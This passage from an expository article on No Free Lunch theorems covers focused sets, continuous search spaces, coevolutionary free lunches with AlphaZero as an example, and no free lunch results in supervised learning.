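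Adaptive algorithms can have focused sets too. In the three-point table, the fixed order finds 0, 1, 1 on the function 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1 on the function 1, 0, 1. The adaptive algorithm finds 1, 0, 1 on the first function and 0, 1, 1 on the second. To construct such a set in general, start with any function and find the one on which the second algorithm produces the list that the first produced on the starting function. Then repeat the step from the new function. The chain eventually returns to its start, and the two algorithms tie over all the functions in it.

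For fixed search orders, repeatedly applying a single permutation produces the chain. Whitley and Rowe relate some focused sets to groups of permutations in this way, while other focused sets have to be computed heuristically. Their results are particularly useful for searches that stop after a few steps, because the algorithms then need to match only on the first few values.

Whitley had earlier found short chains when comparing two encodings of whole numbers, the ordinary binary code and the Gray code, in which consecutive numbers always differ in a single digit. An algorithm performs equally well with either encoding over a chain of at most 2L functions, where L is the number of binary digits. For 20 digits, that is at most 40 functions on a search space of more than a million points.

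Focused sets weaken a common defence of favourite algorithms, which is that the problem set is not closed. Lack of closure proves that some algorithms perform differently on the set, but the two being compared may still tie. However, the partner functions in a focused set can look nothing like a user's problems, so the existence of focused sets does not mean that a particular benchmark is one.

### A 2026 study of apparent violations

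Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, tested the closed case exhaustively on a small scale. The search space had four points, each with a value of 0 or 1, which makes 16 functions. The algorithms were the 24 possible fixed orders for evaluating the points. Sroka counted how many evaluations each algorithm needed to find a 0, and set the count at four for the function with no 0.

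Every order needed 30 evaluations in total. On an efficiency scale where 0 means finding the minimum last and 1 means finding it first, each order averaged 0.71. The theorem predicts this tie, and Igel and Toussaint's formula also gives a total of 30.

Sroka then made two modified sets by replacing 14 of the functions with sums and differences of functions from the original set. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups have different means, gave F = 110.68 and p ≈ 3.6 × 10^−44. Mean efficiency was higher on the original set than on the two modified sets, by 0.33 and 0.34. Sroka interprets such results as "local violations" of the theorem but accepts that it holds globally.

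The evidence does not support that interpretation. Subtracting one of these functions from another, point by point, often gives back the function that the result was meant to replace. For example, (1, 1, 0, 0) minus (0, 1, 0, 0) is (1, 0, 0, 0), which was already in the set. Writing a function as a difference cannot change how an algorithm performs on it. The gap seems to come from the scoring. In one of Sroka's examples, a search order needs four evaluations on a function but supposedly only three when the function is written as a sum. The same order needs one evaluation on one component and two on the other, so the three appears to be the sum of these counts rather than a measurement on the combined function. The analysis of variance also compares sets of functions, whereas the theorem concerns differences between algorithms on one set.

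Sroka's simulations on larger spaces sampled functions of three types and allowed four evaluations per search. At size 30, ten orders ran on 50 functions, and the best and worst differed by 22 to 30 percentage points. At size 100, three orders ran on only three functions, one of each type. Two of the types, functions with about as many 0s as 1s and functions with at least 91 per cent of their values the same, are closed under permutation. All orders must tie over each of these types as a whole, so gaps within them reflect the small samples. The third type, functions whose value depends only on the number of 1s in the input, is not closed. Some orders could have a real advantage on it, but the 16 or 17 functions sampled at size 30 are too few to distinguish that advantage from chance.

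## Infinite and continuous search spaces

The proofs so far count functions, which works only if there are finitely many. Many practical problems involve quantities that vary smoothly, such as the angle of a wing or the dose of a drug. If the baker's dial turns smoothly from 160 to 210 °C, the search space contains every real number in that range. Researchers have published apparently opposite conclusions about whether all algorithms still tie on such a space.

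### Why counting fails

The original theorem assumes that every function is equally probable. Equal probabilities are impossible even for an infinite list such as the whole numbers, because they would add up to more than 1 if each were positive and to zero if each were zero. If an objective function can take any whole number as its value, this problem arises even at a single point in the search space.

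Part of the proof still works for infinite search spaces, because it requires only that each new value be independent of earlier results. Suppose the search space is the whole numbers and a separate fair coin toss sets each score to 0 or 1. Every individual function then has probability zero, but each evaluation still gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the earlier results, so all algorithms tie. Auger and Teytaud (2007) proved in *Continuous lunches are free!* that the natural extension of the theorem fails for countably infinite search spaces, but that some non-trivial priors still produce a tie.

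On a continuous search space, a prior over functions is a **random process**, a collection of random scores, one for each point, with joint probabilities for the scores at any finite number of points. Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015) explain in *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum* that when evaluations are slow or expensive and no formula is available, an engineer can treat the unknown function as a draw from a random process and use that model to choose the next point. This can improve on blind search only if the process does not make all algorithms perform equally well.

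### Auger and Teytaud's result

Auger and Teytaud's main conclusion is that no free lunch does not hold on continuous domains, a result they developed further in a 2010 article. Their theorem requires the random process to be **measurable**, which roughly means that the settings scoring above any given level have a well-defined total length, so that a function has an average over any stretch of the dial. The process must also have what they call a "proper median", which excludes processes that give every setting the same random score.

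Alabert and colleagues judge the theorem correct but find a gap in its proof, where the randomness of the function is confused with that of the algorithm. They prove a similar result without the condition on medians, assuming instead that the scores have finite variance.

Their argument starts from what a tie requires. One algorithm might begin at 170 and 171 °C, and another at 170 and 200 °C. If both are to get the same distribution of results, the scores at 170 and 171 °C must be related in exactly the same way as those at 170 and 200 °C. Every pair of settings must therefore have the same correlation, ρ. If each score has a variance of 1, the mean squared difference between the scores at any two settings is

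1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ),

however close together the settings are.

For measurable functions with finite variance, the average squared difference between a function and a copy of itself shifted along the dial shrinks to zero as the shift shrinks to zero. This is true even of a function with sudden jumps, since a tiny shift changes the score much only near the jumps. So 2(1 − ρ) must be zero, which means that ρ equals 1 and every setting has the same score. The argument does not apply to the original six-setting dial because no shift on it can be smaller than one setting.

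The theorem still allows needle-in-a-haystack functions. Suppose that every setting scores 5 except one, placed at random, which scores 10. An algorithm has zero probability of ever trying that setting, so all algorithms record only 5s. This process is constant in the theorem's sense because any setting named in advance scores 5 with probability 1.

Alabert and colleagues left open whether other processes could produce a tie if the only performance measure were the best value found. Their own method appears to rule this out. If the better of two scores has the same distribution for every pair of settings, then the probability that both scores are below any given level is also the same for every pair. The shift argument then applies to each level separately, and the process must again be constant.

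### Ties without a prior

*Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (Rowe, Vose and Wright, 2009) avoids having to define a uniform distribution by leaving out probability. It compares algorithms by the lists of values they produce when run on every function in a set. Two algorithms perform equally well if they produce the same lists equally often.

As in the finite case, an algorithm never produces the same complete list on two different functions. If one algorithm produces some list on a function f, any other algorithm produces that list on some function f′. Rowe and colleagues use these facts to prove that all algorithms perform equally well over a set of functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, whatever the size of the search space.

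The proof needs a new condition because an infinite search can cover the same space in sequences of different lengths. For example, an algorithm searching the positive whole numbers might normally try all the odd numbers before any even number, which takes two infinite passes. But if the value at 1 is 1, it tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, which takes only one pass. The theorem therefore covers only "efficient" algorithms, which always finish in the shortest possible sequence. A companion theorem drops this condition when performance depends only on an early part of the search, as it does for any finite search of a continuous range.

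Leaving out probability makes the theorem very general, but it also makes a tie less meaningful. In an infinite set, two algorithms can produce a list on "equally many" functions even though one is far more likely to produce it in practice. For example, infinitely many continuous curves pass through any three scores at any three settings. Every algorithm therefore produces every possible list of three scores on the same infinite number of continuous functions. By this count, all three-step searches tie, even though the set of continuous functions is not closed under permutation.

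### Whether the results conflict

The theorems are compatible, because they compare different things under different restrictions.

| Work | What must match for a tie | Restriction | Result for a smooth dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auger and Teytaud | Distribution of performance under a prior | Measurable, with a proper median | No prior produces a tie |
| Rowe and colleagues | Collection of lists over a set of functions | None on the functions | Efficient algorithms tie exactly when the set is closed |
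| Alabert and colleagues | Distribution of lists under a prior | None | Ties exist, for example with independent scores |
| Alabert and colleagues | Distribution of lists under a prior | Measurable, with finite variance | Only constant processes produce a tie |

In the clearest case, every setting on an oven's continuous dial has an independent random score from the same distribution, and all algorithms tie. This process is not measurable, so it does not contradict Auger and Teytaud's result. It is also useless as a model of an oven. If the scores are normally distributed, for instance, almost every function is unbounded in both directions, so there is no best setting.

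Alabert and colleagues also give an example in which all algorithms tie by Rowe and colleagues' criterion but not by their own. A fair coin toss sets the score to 0 or 1 at every setting except one, where 0 has a probability of 2/3. Every assignment of 0s and 1s is still possible, so the set of possible functions is closed. But an algorithm that starts at the exceptional setting is less likely to find a 1 on its first evaluation than one that starts elsewhere.

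Vose (2015), in *Continuous Lunches Are Not Free*, explains why measurability rules out closure under permutation. Suppose a measurable function scores above 5 on one part of the dial and 5 or less on another, and both parts have positive length. A permutation can move the high scores onto a set of points so irregular that it has no well-defined length. The rearranged function is not measurable, so a set of measurable functions that includes the original cannot be closed. Vose concludes that every function in a closed set of measurable functions is constant, except perhaps on a set of points of total length zero.

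Vose calls measurability an "artificial constraint", while Alabert and colleagues consider it very natural once the points have an order and distances between them. Their view is better for optimization, since a function that engineers could not average over an interval does not model anything they measure. Vose is right, however, that an infinite search space does not by itself create a free lunch. Algorithms perform differently over a continuous range of settings because measurability ties the score at each setting to the scores around it.

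### Finite computers

Alabert and colleagues argue that infinite search spaces matter even on digital computers, where one could object that every search space is finite. Their reason is that software can now calculate to any desired precision, so no fixed finite list contains every number a program might try.

A better reply is to accept that the space is finite and examine the functions on it. Suppose a digital dial moves in steps of a thousandth of a degree, which gives 50,001 settings from 160 to 210 °C. If the score never changes by more than one point per degree, the set of possible functions is not closed under permutation, for the same reason as the set with limited steepness on the six-setting dial. The finite theorem itself therefore implies that some algorithms perform differently on these functions.

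The reply depends on a definite limit on steepness. Continuity alone rules out no table of scores on the digital dial, because a continuous curve can pass through any 50,001 scores. Algorithms therefore still tie when each table is equally likely. van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, reach a similar practical conclusion. They accept that no free lunch does not apply to continuous optimization, but see limited value in this because the class of continuous functions is too broad to guide the choice of an algorithm.

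### What particular kinds of structure are worth

Worst-case bounds show how much restricting the class of functions helps. A worst-case bound is the number of evaluations that guarantees a given accuracy on every function in the class, whereas the no free lunch theorems concern averages over functions. For continuous functions in general, no finite number of evaluations is enough, because the function can drop to any depth between two evaluated points.

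A function is **Lipschitz** if its steepness has a fixed limit. Suppose an engineer wants to set ten dials, each scaled from 0 to 1, so that the cost of a process is within 0.01 of the lowest possible. If no dial moves by more than d, the cost changes by at most 2d, where 2 is the Lipschitz constant.

A simple grid search achieves this. It divides each dial into 100 equal parts, which splits the space into 100^10 = 10^20 cells, and evaluates the centre of each cell. Every setting is within 0.005 of some centre on every dial, so its cost is within 0.01 of the cost at that centre. At a billion evaluations per second, the search takes about 3,200 years.

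No algorithm can improve much on the grid's guarantee. Suppose an algorithm makes fewer than 10^20 evaluations, finds a cost of 0 every time and reports one of the points it tried. At least one cell contains no evaluated point. The true function could be 0 outside that cell and fall to −0.01 at its centre without breaking the limit on steepness. The algorithm therefore cannot guarantee an error below 0.01. Adapting to earlier results does not help, because they are all the same. This is another needle-in-a-haystack problem, except that the limit on steepness makes the needle one cell wide.

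With a single variable, the same grid needs only 100 evaluations. A limit on steepness is therefore very useful when there are few variables, but as their number grows, the guarantee requires too many evaluations to be practical.

**Convexity** is a much stronger assumption. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. It can have a flat bottom but not two separate valleys. If a convex function rises in some direction from the current point, no point on the uphill side can have a lower value. A search for the minimum can therefore rule out a large part of the space after one evaluation, provided the evaluation gives the slope as well as the value.

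The centre-of-gravity method uses this by evaluating the balance point of the remaining region at each step. Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any straight cut through the balance point of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37 per cent, on each side. Each evaluation therefore leaves at most 63.2 per cent of the previous volume.

To turn this into a bound on cost, let n be the number of dials, R the difference between the highest and lowest costs, and ε the permitted error. Imagine shrinking the whole space towards the cheapest setting until each side is ε/R of its original length. By convexity, every point in this small copy has a cost within ε of the minimum. The copy has (ε/R)^n of the original volume. Once the remaining region is smaller than that, the method must have eliminated some point of the copy, and it eliminates a point only after evaluating one that is at least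 as cheap. The number of evaluations needed is therefore about

2.18 × n × ln(R/ε).

In the engineer's problem, n is 10, R is at most 2 and ε is 0.01, so 116 evaluations are enough. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 50 more, whereas the Lipschitz grid would need 10^10 times as many as before. These figures count only evaluations, and calculating the balance point of a ten-dimensional region also takes a lot of computation. If an evaluation gives only the cost, the engineer can estimate the slope of a smooth function from ten extra evaluations at nearby points at each step, which raises the total to roughly 1,300.

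Knowing the form of the function helps even more. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) reports that Auger and Teytaud needed four evaluations to minimize a "sphere" function, a round bowl, in two dimensions. If the curvature is known, three suitably chosen evaluations determine the position and depth of the bottom, and the fourth can be at the minimum itself. In ten dimensions, the same method takes 12 evaluations.

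| What the engineer knows about the cost, with ten dials | Evaluations for an error of 0.01 | Evaluations for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| It is continuous | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Its Lipschitz constant is 2 | 10^20 | 10^30 |
| It is also convex, and each evaluation gives the slope | 116 | 166 |
| It is a round bowl of known curvature | 12 | 12 |

The stronger assumptions are also riskier. If the objective function has two local minima, the centre-of-gravity method may eliminate the lower one after a single evaluation on the slope between them. The grid search would still find it, but would take 3,200 years.

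## Games and self-play, where some algorithms are better on average

Most of the free lunches described so far came from restricting the objective functions, for instance by limiting their steepness. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), Wolpert and Macready described how, in searches for a good player of a game, one algorithm can beat another even when every possible function counts equally. This happens because the player's final score depends on games not played during the search.

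### Training a champion

Suppose a programmer has several checkers programs and wants to enter one in a tournament. Each program is a complete strategy, with a reply to every possible position. She has time for a limited number of training games and picks a candidate and an opposing program for each. She then enters one candidate, the **champion**, against an opponent she does not control. Wolpert and Macready call this kind of training **self-play**. It is a form of coevolution, in which candidates earn their scores by interacting with one another.

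Wolpert and Macready score the champion by its worst result against any possible opponent, because the programmer does not know which opponent it will meet. A champion that beats 99 opponents and loses to one therefore scores a loss.

Many problems outside games have the same form. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization* (Popovici, 2017) gives the example of sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. The networks are the candidates, and the lists to be sorted are the opponents. A network sorts every list of n numbers if it sorts all 2^n lists of 0s and 1s, so a network for 16 numbers has 65,536 tests to pass. One evaluation in this kind of search gives only a small part of a candidate's score, whereas in ordinary black-box search it gives the whole score.

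### The assumption that fails

In Wolpert and Macready's framework, each point of the search space X is a pairing of a candidate with an opponent. The function f gives the payoff of each pairing, or a probability distribution over payoffs if chance affects the outcome. After m games, the searcher has a record d_m of pairings and payoffs. As in the 1997 theorem, a search rule uses the record to choose the next pairing. A separate champion rule chooses a candidate from the final record.

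The performance measure is written C(d_m, f). In the original theorem it depends only on the record. In self-play, if c is the champion chosen from d_m, it is

C(d_m, f) = min_o f(c, o),

where the minimum is over every opponent o, including those that c never met in training. Two functions can therefore produce the same record but give the champion different scores.

The 1997 proof works by counting the functions on which an algorithm observes a given list of values. In self-play, this count is still the same for every algorithm, but the list no longer determines the score, so equal counts do not imply equal performance.

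The framework also covers the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown average payouts. The original theorem need not apply there either, in this case because the gambler can return to a machine she has already played.

### Three candidates and two opponents

A small example shows how an algorithm can gain an advantage. There are three candidates, A, B and C, and two opponents, 1 and 2. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The six possible games give 64 possible payoff tables, all weighted equally. The searcher can play only two training games and then picks a champion, which scores 1 if it would beat both opponents.

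Two searches both begin by playing candidate A against opponent 1. If A wins, both then play A against opponent 2. If A loses, the first search drops A and plays B against opponent 1, while the second still plays A against opponent 2. Both searches choose as champion the candidate most likely to be unbeaten and break ties by taking the earliest letter.

| Results for A | Payoff tables | Unbeaten champion if A is dropped after a loss | Unbeaten champion if testing of A continues |
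|---|---|---|---|
| Beats both opponents | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Beats 1, loses to 2 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Loses to 1 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 64 | 32 | 28 |

The searches differ only when A loses its first game. The second search then keeps testing A, which it will not enter, and enters B untested. B is unbeaten on eight of the 32 tables. The first search instead plays B against opponent 1. B wins on 16 tables, so the search enters B, which is unbeaten on eight of them. B loses on the other 16, so the search enters C, which is unbeaten on four of them.

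Both searches produce a loss followed by a win on exactly 16 tables, as the original theorem requires. In the first search, the win is B's, and B is unbeaten on eight of those 16 tables. In the second, the win is A's, but A has already lost, and B is unbeaten on only four of the 16.

The first search ends with an unbeaten champion on every table where the second does, and also on the four tables where A and B both lose to opponent 1 and C is unbeaten. This cannot happen under the original theorem, where the totals are equal and any gain is offset by an equal loss elsewhere.

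Wolpert and Macready argue more generally that an algorithm is more efficient if it stops testing candidates already known to be inferior. This helps only if the games it saves can change the choice of champion. With only two candidates, the two searches in the example would perform equally well, because B is the only sensible choice once A has lost.

How the games are divided can matter even with two candidates and two opponents, which give 16 possible payoff tables. Playing A against both opponents leads to an unbeaten champion on seven of them, while playing each candidate once against opponent 1 does so on six. Seven is the maximum, since each candidate loses at least one game on the other nine tables.

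The advantage also holds when the champion is judged by its average result over both opponents instead of its worst. With three candidates available, the champion chosen by the search that drops A wins about 69 per cent of its games, compared with 62.5 per cent for the search that continues.

### How large the advantage is

Wolpert and Macready's formal proof compares two rules for choosing a champion after the same training games. Given the results of those games, one rule picks the candidate with the highest expected worst payoff and the other picks the candidate with the lowest, so the first rule does better on average. This proves that a free lunch exists, but nobody would use the second rule. *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* also describes some algorithms as superior "for all problems", although this proof establishes superiority only on average.

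Service (2008), in *Co-optimization*, compares only searches that use the same rule for choosing a champion. If the rules could differ, free lunches would always exist, because one rule could pick a bad candidate even after seeing every payoff.

Wolpert and Macready also give a more informative comparison, in which the champion rule is the same and only the choice of games differs. Suppose there are n candidates, n opponents and n training games, and each payoff is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An exhaustive search plays one candidate against every opponent. A spread-out search plays every candidate once. With no training at all, the champion's expected worst payoff is 1/(n + 1). The spread-out search raises this to almost exactly 1/n when n is large, and the exhaustive search raises it to

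(1 + (n/(n + 1))^(n+1)) / (n + 1).

| Candidates, opponents and games | No training | Spread-out search | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.432 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0135 |

For large n, testing a single candidate exhaustively gives a result about 37 per cent better than no training. The champion's worst payoff is still close to zero, because with 100 opponents and unrelated payoffs, almost every candidate does very badly against at least one opponent.

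Training also guarantees very little unless at least one candidate has played every opponent. With 100 candidates and 100 opponents, there are 10,000 possible games. A searcher could play 9,900 of them and still leave each candidate with one untested opponent. Any champion it chose could then get the worst possible payoff against that opponent.

A real opponent may not find the reply that hurts the champion most. Wolpert and Macready examined this in an example with two candidates and two replies to each, where the opponent knew only a fraction of the payoffs. Both the champion and the candidate chosen by the bad rule did better against less informed opponents, and the gap between them was the same whether the opponent knew a quarter of the payoffs or all of them.

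### Coevolution without a champion

Species in nature also adapt to one another, but nobody selects a champion for a final contest. In Wolpert and Macready's model, each point of X consists of the current strategies of all the species, or other agents, and their previous population frequencies. The function f gives the probabilities of the new frequencies. Each species' performance depends only on what happens to it during the process, so the record is enough to determine that performance.

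Wolpert and Macready consider it a reasonable approximation for real biological systems to assume that the same combination of strategies and frequencies never recurs. Under that assumption, the conditions of the original theorem hold, so any two sets of rules for choosing strategies perform equally well, averaged over all f.

This average includes every possible relation between behaviour and reproduction, even one in which being eaten more often makes a species more common. It is therefore a poor guide to which strategies succeed under the relations that exist in nature.

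### Which goals allow free lunches

A search that involves several interacting parts can have a goal other than the best worst-case result. Service calls the definition of success a **solution concept**. In cooperative coevolution, for example, the goal is the combination of parts with the highest joint score. Each evaluation gives the score of a complete combination, so this is ordinary search and the original No Free Lunch theorem applies.

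In *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2008) proposed classifying coevolutionary algorithms by solution concept and ranking the possible solutions for each concept by a general preference relation. There is no free lunch if, for any two search rules, the payoff functions can be matched one-to-one so that the first rule does as well on each function as the second does on its partner. This resembles the finite proof, which matched functions that produced the same list.

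Service acknowledges that the general ranking can fail to rank two candidates even when one has a higher worst payoff than the other. Candidates that tie under this framework may therefore still differ in a way that matters to the programmer.

Search with several objectives shows how much depends on what the algorithm learns from each evaluation. Suppose the baker scores every loaf for both taste and texture. One pair of scores **dominates** another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The **Pareto front** is the set of available pairs that no other available pair dominates.

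Corne and Knowles (2003) confirmed that the original theorem extends to such problems. The baker can treat each pair of scores as a single value in Y, and the proof works as before. They also proved that all algorithms perform equally well on average over the set of all problems with a given Pareto front. Reassigning the pairs among the oven settings does not change the front, so this set is closed under permutation.

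These results assume a performance measure that scores each algorithm separately. Corne and Knowles point out that researchers in this field often use comparative measures, which depend on the results of two or more algorithms. Such measures can distinguish between algorithms with equal averages, as head-to-head comparisons do for a single objective.

Some algorithms can also do better on average when the searcher can test one objective at a time. This is possible in Pareto coevolution, where each opponent or test counts as a separate objective. In *Free Lunches in Pareto Coevolution*, Service and Tauritz (2009) proved that free lunches exist in this setting and constructed an algorithm that performs better on average than all traditional multi-objective algorithms.

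The proof uses certificates, which are partial results that settle a comparison. Suppose there are 100 tests, and candidate A does better than B on the first but worse on the second. Neither can dominate the other, whatever happens on the remaining 98 tests. These four evaluations settle the comparison, whereas an algorithm that always runs every test on both candidates needs 200.

### What this explains about AlphaZero

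AlphaZero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its neural network estimates the chance of winning from a position and suggests moves to examine. The program uses the results of self-play to adjust the network.

The original theorem does not rule out that such a system's choice of training games is better than others on average, because its strength depends on games against opponents it has not met. But the advantage Wolpert and Macready identified comes only from using evaluations more carefully. Under their uniform average, a win against one opponent is no evidence about the result against the next, and the smallest change to a program can reverse all its results. In the figures for 100 candidates, even the exhaustive search gains little under these conditions.

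In chess and Go, a program that defends well against one opponent will usually defend well against others, and a lesson from one position often applies to similar positions. AlphaZero could improve through self-play because the games it played have this structure.

AlphaZero's network also needed an inductive bias that suited the game's structure. It was convolutional, so it applied the same small filters across the whole board, and a pattern learned in one corner could help it recognise the same pattern in another. If an engineer scrambled the squares in the network's input, the game and its payoffs would stay the same, but the filters would no longer operate on neighbouring squares. The network would probably learn much more slowly, although Wolpert and Macready's theorem applies equally to both versions.

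## No free lunch in learning from examples

A game-playing network has to judge positions that never came up in its training. This is a case of supervised learning, in which a program sees some inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of others. A search succeeds by finding a good point among those it evaluates, but a learner is useful only if those predictions are right. The simplest no free lunch theorem for learning has an even shorter proof than the theorem for search.

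### Counting the functions that fit

With n inputs and k possible labels, k^n functions assign a label to every input. The learner has to predict one of them, the target, from training data that give its labels at m of the inputs. A function that fits these data can have any label at each of the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) functions fit. Fixing the label at one of those inputs leaves n − m − 1 free, so each possible label there occurs in the same number of fitting functions, k^(n−m−1).

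Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example with 19 inputs and 19 labels, both numbered from 0 to 18. In the training data, input 4 has label 4, input 8 has label 8 and input 11 has label 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these data. About 15 quintillion of them give input 0 the label 0, exactly as many give it the label 1, and so on up to label 18.

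Most people would guess that input 0 has the label 0, because the function f(x) = x fits the data. The cubic function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with each result replaced by its remainder after division by 19, fits equally well because the product is zero at all three training inputs, but it gives input 0 the label 9.

Under a uniform prior, as in the proof for search, the values already seen give no information about the others, so each label at input 0 still has a probability of 1/19. Even if 18 inputs have matched f(x) = x, the probability that the last one will match is still 1/19.

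Testing guesses on extra data does not help either. Suppose a statistician randomly picks a function that fits the examples, checks it on five more inputs, and picks another if it fails. About one function in 2.5 million passes, and it is no more reliable than the others on the remaining 11 inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues describe this process in terms of natural selection. Each creature in an infinite population is born with one of the functions, and each day only those that label that day's input correctly survive. If every function is equally common at the start, 1 in 19 creatures survives the first day, and the survival rate on the fourth day is still 1 in 19.

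### Wolpert's theorem

A learner can get its training inputs right by memorizing them. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, therefore used **off-training-set error**, the error rate on inputs outside the training data. He proved that all learners have the same expected off-training-set error, averaged uniformly over all targets, if every wrong label counts as one error.

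Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is tasty or not. After a learner has seen six kinds, there are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it makes no errors under one of the four, one error under two of them and two errors under the last, so its average error rate on those two kinds is 50 per cent. The same is true for every set of training data that leaves some kinds out, and therefore for the average over all such sets.

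The result depends on how one measures error. Wolpert points out that learners can differ on average under other measures, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. If the baker has to predict scores from 0 to 10, always predicting 5 gives an average squared error of 10 over all functions, while always predicting 0 gives 35. This advantage comes from choosing a number in the middle of the range, not from the training data.

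### Cross-validation and its reverse

Cross-validation is a standard way to choose among learners. In its simplest form, it trains each candidate on part of the data, counts the errors on the rest and selects the candidate with the fewest. Anti-cross-validation selects the candidate with the most errors. In Wolpert's best-known example, the two methods perform equally well under the uniform average.

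The 19-input problem shows why. Let the candidates be f(x) = x and the cubic function, and suppose that a check at input 5 finds the label 5. The first candidate predicted 5 and the cubic predicted 4, so cross-validation selects f(x) = x and the reverse procedure selects the cubic. The candidates disagree at all 15 remaining inputs. Of the 19^15 functions that fit the four known labels, equally many agree with each candidate at any one of these inputs. Averaged over those functions, each candidate is therefore right at only about 0.8 inputs out of 15, even though the check showed that f(x) = x was right at input 5.

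### Every learner fails on some learnable target

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's 2014 textbook on machine learning contains a different theorem under the same name. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) restates it with explicit figures. If the number of training examples is at most half the number of possible inputs, then for every learner there is a target function and a distribution of inputs on which its error rate is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The target is learnable, because a program that always outputs that function makes no errors.

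The proof for m examples uses 2m equally likely inputs and every possible way of labelling each one 0 or 1. The examples cover at most m of these inputs, so the learner has not seen a new input at least half the time. Averaged over all labellings, it is wrong half the time on unseen inputs. Its average error rate is therefore at least 1/4, so its expected error rate must be at least 1/4 on at least one labelling.

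Let q be the probability that the error rate on this labelling reaches 1/8. The error rate is at most 1 when it does and below 1/8 when it does not, so

1/4 ≤ q + (1 − q)/8,

which gives q ≥ 1/7. With ten labels instead of two, the expected error rate is at least 0.45, and the probability rises to at least 37 per cent.

The proof averages uniformly over targets to show that a bad target exists, but the conclusion does not depend on all targets being equally likely.

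| | Wolpert | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David |
|---|---|---|
| Targets considered | All, with equal weight | One bad target for each learner |
| Inputs that count towards the error | Only those outside the training data | All |
| Training data | Any amount that leaves some inputs unseen | At most half as many examples as inputs |
| Conclusion | All learners have the same average error | Every learner fails where some other learner succeeds |

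The textbook theorem rules out only a universal learner, one that succeeds wherever success is possible. It does not rule out one learner being better than another on almost every target.

### Why learners use limited hypothesis classes

Since no learner can succeed on every target with few examples, a designer has to exclude most functions in advance. The remaining functions are the learner's **hypothesis class**. A common method, **empirical risk minimization**, picks the function in this class that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

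If the class has N members and the m examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected error rate of the chosen member exceeds that of the best member by at most

√(ln N / 2m).

Suppose each input has 20 yes-or-no features, so there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. For a class of a million rules, 691 examples are enough to get within ten percentage points of the best rule. For the class of all possible functions, the formula gives about 36 million. Better methods may need fewer, but the textbook theorem shows that no learner can guarantee good results on all these functions from 524,288 examples, half the number of possible inputs.

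Infinite classes need another measure of size. The **Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension** is the largest number of inputs that members of a class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane into two labelled halves, it is three. If a class can label some set of 2m inputs in every way, the proof of the textbook theorem applies even when the target is known to be in the class, so m examples cannot guarantee a low error rate. If the VC dimension is infinite, this is true for every m, so no fixed number of examples is enough.

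A small class of functions prevents overfitting, where a function fits the training data much better than it fits new data. The class can still underfit, meaning that none of its functions is close to the target. Ebtekar and colleagues compare two classes on the same 19 inputs: the 361 functions of the form ax + b and the 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Both classes have the same guarantee against overfitting, but each fits most samples from the other badly. People tend to find the first class more natural, yet it does badly even on the simple function that is 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest.

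Wolpert also warned that a low training error, a large training set and a small VC dimension do not together make a low off-training-set error probable. This is consistent with the VC guarantee, which limits the probability, calculated before the data are seen, that the training error will be far from the true error. Under a uniform average, members of a small class hardly ever fit a large training set well, and when one does, the fit is due to chance.

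### When some inputs are much more common than others

The textbook proof makes 2m inputs equally likely, but in practice a few inputs may be common and most very rare. Suzuki and Wang take this into account by using **Rényi entropy**. If Q(x) is the probability of input x, the Rényi entropy of order α, for α from 0 up to but not including 1, is

H_α = ln(Σ_x Q(x)^α) / (1 − α).

The exponential of H_α is roughly an effective number of inputs. It equals N for every α when there are N equally likely inputs. When α is 1/2, the exponential is about 17 if one input has a probability of 90 per cent and 100 others share the remaining 10 per cent equally.

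Their version of the theorem allows only distributions whose effective number of inputs is at most 2m. Every learner with m examples or fewer still has a target and an allowed distribution on which it fails, with the same figures of 1/8 and 1/7. The proof picks 2m inputs, makes them equally likely and applies the original theorem. The bad case is therefore still a uniform distribution on a smaller set, and the theorem does not show that uneven distributions with the same entropy are equally hard.

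Suzuki and Wang also prove a bound in the other direction. For any deterministic learner that ignores the order of its examples, the training error will probably be close to the true error once the number of examples is large compared with the effective number of inputs. They call the result tight, but it is tight only in how the number of examples required grows with the entropy. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, their formula requires about 800 million examples to keep the gap between the two errors to at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, while their lower bound is 500. The error can also be high when the gap is small, since a learner that ignores its data makes about as many errors on the training set as elsewhere.

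### No best learner for endless sequences

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger results that do not average over targets. In his setting, a learner predicts each digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the earlier ones. It succeeds if it makes only a finite number of mistakes.

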